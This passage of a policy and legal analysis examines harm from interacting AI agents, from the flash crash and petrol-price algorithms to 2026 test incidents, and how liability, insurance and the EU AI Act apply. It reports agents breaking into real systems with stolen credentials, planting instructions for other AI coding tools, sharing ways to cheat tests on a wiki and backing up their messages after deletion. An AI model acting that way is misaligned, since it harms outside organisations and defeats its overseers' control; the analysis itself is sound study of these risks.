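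High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The contract's price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, until an automatic five-second pause in trading stopped this feedback loop.

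The disruption spread to individual shares. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those shortly before. Most prices recovered within about half an hour, but investors who had sold at less extreme prices still lost money. People still dispute the cause. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that contributed to the fall, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016. Even if he made the market more fragile, the selling program and the traders' responses show how separate systems can amplify each other's effects while following their instructions.

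The second precedent concerns prices at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied it in a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in how a station set prices, such as more frequent changes or faster responses to rivals. A station's reasons for adopting the software might also affect its profits, so they used adoption across its brand to help isolate the software's effect.

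After stations adopted the software, profit margins rose only at those with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted it. The economists inferred that the software had weakened competition. If it had simply predicted demand better, margins should also have risen at stations that had no competitors or adopted alone.

Their 2020 working paper estimated that margins rose by 28% in two-station markets where both stations had adopted the software. It also found that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, which would fit software that gradually learned not to undercut its rival. The economists did not observe how the software chose prices or any agreement between stations, so the evidence of collusion is indirect. The higher margins are still evidence of harm to drivers, and an inspector who examined only one station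 would have missed the cause.

### Other cases from 2025 and 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. The prompts described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

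In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. One was a security company's automated scanner, which treated packages from the registry as safe to install. Through the scanner, Claude obtained the company's credentials and used them to get into more of its systems. The harm spread from one company to another through two automated systems, and Claude had not known that the security company existed. In the incident that Anthropic considers the most serious, a model reached several hundred rows of another company's data, but it attacked the company directly and a network played little part.

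Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found agents cooperating across separate test runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Agents also planted instructions meant for other companies' AI coding tools. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, so this case shows only exposure to harm.

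OpenAI's agents caused some harm to DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers. They made more than 15,000 edits, using its pages to share ways of cheating on tests. A human moderator started cleaning up the pages on 2 June, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. The agents later detected the deletions and made backup copies. The moderators lost time and temporarily lost control of their site, but there is no sign of a large financial loss. OpenAI told Reuters that this activity was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face.

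All of those agents were being tested. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 for AI agents owned by members of the public, is closer to the open networks that worry researchers. The security firm Wiz found that a badly configured database exposed about 1.5 million access tokens, which an intruder could have used to impersonate agents on the site. Moltbook fixed the problem after Wiz reported it. The finding does not establish that anyone used the tokens to cause harm.

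In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens for Drift, an AI chat product that businesses use on their websites, and used them to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that the thefts might have affected more than 700 organisations. People planned the attack, and it did not depend on the chatbot making a mistake, so it is best described as misuse that spread through the connections of a popular AI product.

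Outages show correlated failure more directly. On 10 June 2025, a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers, and ChatGPT and products built on OpenAI's models malfunctioned together for hours. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, disrupted both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A firm that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both. Both outages clearly disrupted users, but it is much less clear how much money users lost or whether anyone was seriously harmed.

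### What the missing data hides

Most of these cases crossed company boundaries in some way, but none closely matches the infusion-pump example, in which ordinary commercial agents caused harm while working roughly as intended. The flash crash and the petrol stations come closest, and neither involved language models. The damage companies have described from the agents' own actions in 2026 consists mainly of stolen credentials, limited data access and clean-up work. This record doesn't show that networks of AI agents have caused catastrophic losses.

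It is also a poor guide to how often harm occurs, because victims may not notice. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had breached Hugging Face, even though it ran the test and held the logs.

Companies may also withhold what they find. Independent researchers uncovered the wiki case, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI, then counted 18 more sites the agents had apparently used. Nolan reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, although the European Commission had received a report about the wiki. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI says neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misaligned behaviour during training and testing.

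Public databases do not provide the missing evidence. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents that contains at least three AI-generated entries on the wiki case. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the case to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023, but the edits began in May 2026. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the case with the attack on Hugging Face. Counting entries would therefore give the wrong number of incidents and the wrong trend.

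To calculate a rate of harm, researchers would need an accurate count of harmful incidents and an estimate of how many agents interact and how often. They would also need records from both sides of an exchange. AI developers and AISI could reconstruct their cases because they had kept detailed transcripts of their tests. An ordinary business may keep much less, and a hospital that ran short of pumps because of an exchange between agents might record only a supplier's mistake.

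## Why might liability, contracts and insurance not be enough?

Private law deters careless use of AI agents only if the people harmed find out who caused the harm, sue and collect damages. If careless use of AI agents leaves a hospital short of pumps and the hospital blames its supplier's mistake, it may never sue whoever used the agents. But a regulator could also miss the agents' role, so the weakness of lawsuits does not by itself justify regulation.

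### Four tests for choosing between liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) is the best-known comparison of liability and regulation. Shavell asks whether private parties or the state know more about a risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether that party would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that liability suits the typical accident, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct rules.

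The test of knowledge usually favours liability, because a company understands its own operations better than an official does. With network harm, the knowledge is split. The wholesaler can learn how often its agent misreads a file, but not how many purchasing agents act on its figures or how many rivals run the same model. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), analyses a similar case, in which each firm knows one part of the harm it might do and only the regulator knows another part, which is common to all firms. If firms underestimate the common part, they take too little care, and a regulatory standard can correct this. But nobody yet knows the common part for networks of AI agents, so a regulator would first need the power to collect that information from many companies.

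People are unlikely to sue when harm is hard to trace or thinly spread. German drivers who paid slightly more for petrol had little reason to hire a lawyer, even if they suspected the software was responsible. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes the usual remedy, multiplying the damages. If injurers pay for only one harm in four, courts can award four times the loss so that the average payment equals the average harm. Courts could not calculate the multiplier for network harm because nobody knows what share of cases goes unnoticed.

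Administrative cost favours liability, because courts and lawyers cost money only after something has gone wrong, whereas an inspectorate also has to visit firms that would never have hurt anyone. According to *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, tort is therefore more effective for very unlikely events. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives, and a dispute over the agents of several firms would probably cost more than most. Courts also make mistakes, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, find that safety standards can make society better off by reducing the risk of litigation. A cautious company might therefore prefer a clear rule.

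### When the harm exceeds what a firm owns

Liability fails most clearly when a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets runs agents that have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss to other people. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm's expected liability is at most $1 million a year because it cannot lose more than it owns.

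A precaution that costs $20 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm, for a net gain to society of $30 million. But the firm would save only $0.5 million in expected liability, so the precaution would leave it $19.5 million worse off.

In Shavell's model, a firm chooses the amount it spends on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is what the firm spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, q is the chance that a victim sues, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × h. But the firm ignores any harm above y, and if victims sue only half the time, its saving from the precaution falls to $0.25 million.

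Lawyers call a party that cannot pay in full "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a party's incentive to take care depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care, so taking the precaution would free it from liability. In the example, a firm would need assets of more than $40 billion before strict liability made the precaution worthwhile, but only $20 billion under negligence. Few businesses that use purchasing agents own that much.

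Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. A fair premium for full cover would be $100 million a year, but the firm would not buy it voluntarily, because most of the money would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. If the law required cover, the effect on the firm's incentive would depend on what the insurer could observe.

| Legal arrangement for the firm with $1 billion | Yearly saving from the $20 million precaution | Would the firm take it? |
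|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $0.5 million | No |
| Negligence, no insurance | $1 million | No |
| Strict liability, compulsory full insurance, insurer can check the precaution | $50 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, compulsory full insurance, insurer cannot check it | Nothing | No |

Where insurance works, it has an advantage over a safety rule. The insured firm would pay $70 million a year ($20 million for the precaution and $50 million for the lower premium), so it would run the agents only if they were worth at least that much to it. A firm that only complied with a rule would pay the $20 million and leave other people to bear the remaining $50 million of expected harm.

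A network can weaken firms' incentives to take precautions even when they can pay for the harm. Suppose 100 firms with $1 billion each would share the $100 billion loss equally. Victims would receive full compensation, but a firm that bought the $20 million precaution alone would save only $500,000. If all 100 split the cost, each would pay $200,000 and save $500,000. But they would have to find each other and agree, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

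### Proving who caused the harm

A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the pump case, that is true of both companies. The shortage would not have happened if either the wholesaler's agent had read the line correctly or the hospital group's agent had kept the standing order. A court would then have to divide the loss between the companies, which requires a record of what each agent received and did.

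Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, considers a case in which one company's agent hands work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's agent. Software chose the partners during the task, so no person picked that combination. Product liability law has rules for companies that assemble products from other companies' parts, but it assumes that somebody selected the parts in advance. The rule that employers answer for their employees requires someone who authorised the act, and the authorisation becomes unclear as work passes between companies. Courts can hold several wrongdoers jointly responsible, but the victim must show what each contributed, and most exchanges between agents leave no usable log.

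Srinivasan suggests that legislators could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. That would spare victims much of the work of finding out who was responsible. She also wants the law to require a record of every hand-off. Even a system that relied on lawsuits would therefore need at least one rule that applies before any harm occurs.

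Records would not settle every case. In the earlier model of spreading errors, raising each agent's contacts from 16 to 20 made a large outbreak possible. If 1,000 firms each add four contacts per agent, they cross that threshold together. Almost nothing would have changed if any one firm had not added them, so each can truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement to prove which defendant caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken sue several manufacturers, although she couldn't identify which one had made the pills. Each manufacturer would pay according to its share of the market. But those companies had sold essentially the same drug, and a chain of different AI agents has no equivalent of a market share.

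Correlated failures are easier to trace. If agents at forty hospital groups run on the same model and fail on the same morning, investigators will soon suspect the model. The difficulty is then the size of the combined claim.

### Contracts and the people outside them

Contracts let companies settle many of these questions in advance. The wholesaler could guarantee its stock figures, and the hospital group could insist on compensation if they were wrong. But these terms protect only the companies that agree to them. Software suppliers also commonly cap what they owe a customer, often at the fees the customer has paid, and a patient who needed a pump had no say in that cap.

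Tort law may cover a patient's physical injury, but another hospital that only had to pay more for scarce pumps would struggle to recover the extra cost, because English and American courts usually reject negligence claims from people who have lost only money and had no dealings with the defendant. The two contracting companies also have little reason to protect outsiders in their contract. They may agree on a lower price in return for fewer checks, which leaves the added risk with patients.

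### Why insurers limit correlated losses

Insurance works best when claims are independent. In the earlier example, 1,000 firms each face a 1% monthly risk of an AI failure. If each failure leads to a $1 million claim, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a month on average. If the failures are independent, the chance that claims reach $25 million in a month is below 1 in 10,000, so a $25 million reserve is ample. If all the firms use one model and always fail together, there is a 1% chance each month that the insurer owes $1 billion.

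The expected claims are the same, but the insurer now needs 40 times as much capital, and investors want a return on it. At a 10% annual return, the capital costs $2.5 million a year in the first case and $100 million in the second. With expected claims of $120 million a year, the total cost of covering each firm rises from about $122,500 to $220,000. Many insurers would rather cap the cover or refuse it.

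In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain business policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an error by one AI provider that led to thousands of claims at once. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. However, an insurer may obtain permission simply to keep its options open, and AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at the time.

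Compulsory insurance also works only if insurers can observe how careful their clients are, and an audit of one firm would not show how many others use the same model. An insurer with many clients could spot this overlap more easily than any of them, because it could ask each one which model it uses. It could then charge clients more for using popular models, but it would still not know which models its competitors' clients use.

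### The legal case for society-wide regulation

The American law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that enforcement after harm has occurred is not enough on its own. Courts are likely to be short of time and resources, AI harms are often hard to trace to a wrongdoer, cases move slowly, and the penalties may be too small to deter anyone. They suggest a licensing regime under which firms would need approval before developing a new AI system or applying one in a new context. They think voluntary standards would not be enough because competing companies gain too much from being first.

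By "systemic" regulation they mean rules for AI as a technology, including its research and development, as well as for particular uses such as credit scoring. They give four main reasons for it. First, some risks are inherent in the technology wherever people use it. Second, passing a separate law for each risk would be slow and leave gaps. Third, once a developer releases a model, other people connect it to tools and use it for purposes the developer never planned. Fourth, rules for the technology as a whole may cover harms that nobody has predicted. The third reason bears most directly on network risk, because the links between agents form after release.

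Arbel and colleagues would regulate before there is firm evidence of how likely a disaster is. They favour a "maximin" approach, in which policymakers compare the worst plausible outcome of each policy and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Critics say this would sacrifice large benefits to avoid remote dangers. Arbel and colleagues reply that regulation is not a ban, that officials could relax it in an emergency, and that avoiding extinction may justify giving up even enormous gains. That reply is weaker for network risks, where the documented harm is modest and the worst plausible case may fall far short of extinction. Their points about tracing harm and slow enforcement hold without this argument.

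The licensing scheme could still miss a network failure. An official could approve the wholesaler's agent and the hospital group's agent separately without considering what happens when one messages the other.

Arbel and colleagues still see a role for lawsuits, which can expose a dangerous product sooner than lobbying and lead to a remedy before a legislature acts. Shavell's model also generally favours combining regulation with liability. The regulator sets a minimum level of care, and the threat of liability pushes the riskiest firms above it, so the minimum can be lower than it would be under regulation alone. If firms expect to pay very little, liability adds nothing to regulation.

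### Could better liability law do the job?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks lawmakers should repair liability law and build AI governance around it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that tort law directly addresses the central problem, which is that AI developers create risks for other people. He rejects the view that it should serve only as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. His summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two defects in American law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation.

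Weil would apply strict liability to frontier AI development, which he compares in Noema to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. He would also make insurance compulsory, with requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks. For disasters too large for any insurer, he proposes to "pull forward" the liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to a catastrophe, so that developers would expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

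Punitive damages for smaller accidents could work for the firm with $1 billion. Its expected harm is $100 million a year and its expected liability is $1 million, which leaves $99 million uncovered. If the same weakness in its agents also caused a $10 million accident about once every ten years, a court could cover that gap by adding $990 million in punitive damages each time. The firm would then owe $1 billion per accident, which it could just pay. The $20 million precaution, if it halved both risks, would now save the firm about $50 million a year. But if the smaller accident happened only once a century, the court would need to add $9.9 billion, and the firm would again be judgment proof.

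Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce smaller accidents first as a warning. Companies might also prevent small accidents without reducing the large risk, so he wants the damages formula to depend heavily on how closely the two are connected.

Network risks may often lack useful warning shots. A history of small, harmless cascades would be little help in judging how close a network was to the point where a large one becomes possible. Weil concedes that making a leading AI lab pay for the harm caused when its progress prompts competitors to rush would be neither appropriate nor feasible. Network harm raises a similar difficulty whenever one company's conduct is dangerous only because of how others respond.

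In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that existing governance can cope if software design steadily improves. Agency law governs people who act on someone else's behalf, such as an employee who signs contracts for a company. Desai and Riedl do not think courts should simply apply it to software, which does not respond to penalties as a person does. They use it as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as agents that exceed their authority or serve someone else's interests. Part of their solution is to use application programming interfaces, the channels through which one program asks another to do something. Developers could also train agents to follow duties of loyalty, and design them to explain their actions so that users can stop or reverse a mistake.

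This answer is persuasive for the pump shortage. The other supplier's ordering system could require a person's confirmation before cancelling a hospital's standing order, and this wouldn't need a new law. Loyalty to the owner helps less when the victim is a stranger, because a pricing agent that keeps petrol expensive is serving its owner well. Interfaces can also be used in unexpected ways, as OpenAI discovered when its agents turned a service for installing software into a message board.

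### California's suit against OpenAI

Some officials are confident in existing law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told The San Francisco Standard that antitrust, consumer protection and criminal laws all apply to AI (*California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). He was discussing harm to children, and he left it to OpenAI to decide how to make ChatGPT safer because the state was "interested in the outcome". He said that the state had many tools, but not that new laws were unnecessary.

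He is now testing some of them on the Hugging Face break-in. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. One alleges unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety. The other alleges a public nuisance, which in California means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

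Foreseeability will probably be an important point of dispute. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the complaint cites the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the state's argument succeeds, the state may have to show only that the testing was unsafe, not that anyone expected hundreds of agents to cooperate.

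The case also shows that a victim may not sue. Hugging Face, the main victim, chose not to, so the claim depends on a public official, Bonta, whose office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. He is enforcing public law after the event. A private claimant would have had fewer means of investigating before going to court.

The civil penalties in California's suit against OpenAI could be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The state may count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the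 practices it is suing over. Florida's June suit over ChatGPT's risks to the public may reveal more about how ordinary tort law applies to an AI developer, because its claims are broader. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among them, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

California has an unusually easy case on causation because one company ran all the agents, kept the transcripts and published an account of what happened. A claimant in the pump case would have to pursue two companies and might have no transcripts.

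The most important remedy may be the court order Bonta wants, which would force OpenAI to change its practices. A judge would then be setting safety requirements for OpenAI's future tests, much as a regulator would. Other AI labs could treat the order as a warning, but it would not bind them.

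## How far does existing law reach network risks?

A statute can bind every company of a certain kind, unlike a court order against one company. Several governments have already made such rules for AI. These rules cover some of the companies that might be involved in a network failure, but they rarely make anyone responsible for how different companies' systems behave together.

A hypothetical payment failure shows where existing law has gaps. Thousands of businesses use the same AI agent to pay their suppliers. When a payment is slow, the agent splits it into smaller ones and tries again. A payment processor's fraud-detection agent holds back sudden bursts of small payments because thieves often make them. A large bank's cash-management agent delays outgoing payments when incoming ones slow down.

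One morning, routine maintenance slows payments for a few minutes. The payment agents split their payments, the fraud agent holds them, and the bank's agent delays its own payments because less money is coming in. More payments are late, so the payment agents split those too. By noon, two million people are waiting for their wages. Staff switch off the agents and the payments clear by evening. Nobody is physically hurt, but the delays have cost about $300 million in late fees and emergency borrowing.

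Each agent did what its maker designed it to do. The law treats the three makers very differently. A leading AI lab built the payment agent on its own frontier model, a mid-sized software company built the fraud agent on a model licensed from another developer, and the bank built its agent on a small open model.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act regulates "artifacts", meaning individual models and systems whose risks a particular company can supposedly identify and manage. But an agent's risks depend heavily on its surroundings, such as its tools and permissions. The Act's definition of systemic risk largely supports this criticism.

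The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply only to models with systemic risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", according to the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from a model to the products that companies build on it.

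High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, although the Commission's thinking on agents is still preliminary.

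In the payment failure, the lab's model would be over the threshold and the bank's small model would not, but even the lab might have had no duty to look for this risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* concludes, with some regret, that a risk counts as "specific" only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. The bank's small model contributed to the failure just as the lab's model did, so the lab could reasonably argue that the risk was not specific to advanced models.

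The same paper points out that an older model can drop out of the category when newer ones overtake it, even if its use hasn't changed. This is a poor fit for network risk, because an older model that thousands of companies have built into their products may have far more connections than the newest one.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how developers of these models can meet their duties. It is voluntary, but a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. By mid-2026 it had 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has not signed, and X signed only the safety and security chapter (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

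Signatories to the safety chapter must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the code lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems as possible sources. Their tests must examine how a model behaves when it can use tools and pursue a goal over many steps.

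The code therefore comes closer to covering network risk than the Act's definition does. A lab that signed the code should at least have considered how its payment agent would interact with other companies' agents. But the lab could not have tested the payment agent against a fraud agent and a bank's agent that it had never seen.

The code also leaves developers a lot of choice about what to do next. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, it mentions safeguards for groups of agents, such as ways to identify each agent, shared communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. It does not require any of them, so the lab could decide they were unsuitable or unnecessary and would only have to justify that decision.

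### High-risk systems and incident reports

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring, recruitment software and safety components in transport as examples. The Act's list of high-risk uses also covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list does not include ordinary payments, so an agent built only to pay bills or detect payment fraud would probably fall outside it.

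The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose AI system as high-risk unless its provider clearly and consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and other materials. If the lab sold its payment agent as an all-purpose office assistant, the agent might therefore be high-risk, while the fraud agent would not be. The difference would come from how the companies described their products, even though both agents contributed equally to the failure. Classification is hard even without such cases. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

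One of the high-risk rules does cover interactions, requiring providers to make their systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from contact with other systems. This might have led the lab to test how its agent responded to repeated delays. However, the rule is mainly about keeping the system itself working, and the payment agent kept working throughout. The trouble came from the effect of its extra payments on everyone else.

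Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to a national authority. Under the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after it learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause.

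The payment failure might not count as a serious incident, because the Act covers disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is "serious and irreversible", and these payments cleared the same evening. A regulator might still treat the $300 million as serious harm to property, which the Act also counts as a serious incident.

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the Commission's draft guidance on these reports wrongly assumes that one system causes an incident through a single event. In the payment failure, thousands of delays built up, none of which would have been worth reporting on its own. The paper recommends that the guidance cover interactions and cumulative harm, and give users, researchers and whistleblowers a clear way to report.

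The Act is more flexible than the draft guidance Gardhouse and colleagues describe. It covers incidents to which a system contributes indirectly, and a provider does not need proof that its system was the cause. The greater difficulty is that the provider may never suspect a connection. The fraud agent's maker would see that its product had stopped many suspicious payments, which is what customers bought it to do. Gardhouse and colleagues add that system providers have no specific duty to report what their investigations find, so the findings of even three careful investigations might never be combined.

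These rules also have little practical effect yet. In July 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Article 73 is in a different part of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that define those systems.

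### Who could step in?

Three authorities might examine the three agents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents, test models and order corrective measures. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office also oversees AI systems whose maker developed the underlying model, so it would generally be responsible for the lab's payment agent.

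The fraud agent runs on another company's model, so a national authority would oversee it. A financial supervisor might oversee the bank's agent, because the AI Office's exclusive powers do not cover certain systems of financial institutions, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes. Each authority could do its job properly and find that the agent it oversees worked as intended.

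Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which several companies share control and none has the full picture. Some companies fall outside the Act's main categories, such as one that supplies a tool for agents but makes neither the model nor the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already submit. That would help, but the current reports would not include the most useful information in this case, the order in which the three agents responded to each other.

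The outage would be easier to detect under financial law. EU rules require banks and payment companies to report major IT failures, whether or not AI caused them, and central banks oversee important payment systems. A supervisor would therefore hear about the failure within hours and could press the bank and the processor to fix it. The supervisor might take much longer to learn that the lab's payment agent was sending the extra payments.

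The AI Office has begun to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, some about safety and security. More than 30 other companies received questions about copyright and training data. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, whether the incidents had any effects in the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings by January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it requested information and is assessing the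 replies.

These cases may show how far the Act applies before a product goes on sale. The Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. That argument would be easier to make against one lab that ran hundreds of agents than against three companies that did not know their products would interact.

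### Would the Digital Services Act work better?

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes four levels of systemic risk: reliance on one model, failures across several models, AI built into large platforms and AI built into institutions. For example, X created a platform risk when it carried sexualised images of real people that its chatbot Grok had made without their consent. Police create an institutional risk when they rely on predictions that repeat past bias.

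The payment failure is mainly a multi-model risk, but it is partly a single-model risk because it involves thousands of identical payment agents. The paper's criteria for systemic risk are the scale of the risk, whether society suffers more than the sum of individual losses, how hard the harm is to reverse and how unpredictably it spreads. None of these criteria requires an especially advanced model.

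This is one reason the paper prefers the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, to the AI Act's treatment of systemic risk. The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A service isn't exempt just because a rival has built something more sophisticated. The DSA also doesn't require a risk to have a significant impact on the EU market, which can be hard to show for harms such as discrimination or damage to democratic debate.

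The AI Act covers problems that pass from a model to the products built on it, whereas the DSA covers harm that spreads among a platform's users. The DSA requires platforms to examine how their own design contributes to that spread, including the software that recommends posts. A similar duty for payment networks would get much closer to the cause of the failure than testing each agent's model.

However, the DSA lists types of systemic risk without defining the term, and critics the paper cites think this leaves too much room for political pressure and for negotiation by the platforms. The list covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and harm to health or children. A delay in paying wages does not fit any of these well.

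The DSA would not apply to the payment failure in any case, because no very large platform or search engine was involved. It has been more useful when AI is used on such platforms. In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok's images, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The paper recommends that companies in such cases assess the model and the platform together, because an error rate that is harmless in a chatbot can become a serious problem when a platform shows the results to millions of people.

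### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

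The lab would probably have to obey this law, but the payment failure would not count as a catastrophic risk under it. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have done something on a specified list, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The payment agent did nothing on the list, so the law wouldn't cover the failure even if the losses had been ten times as large.

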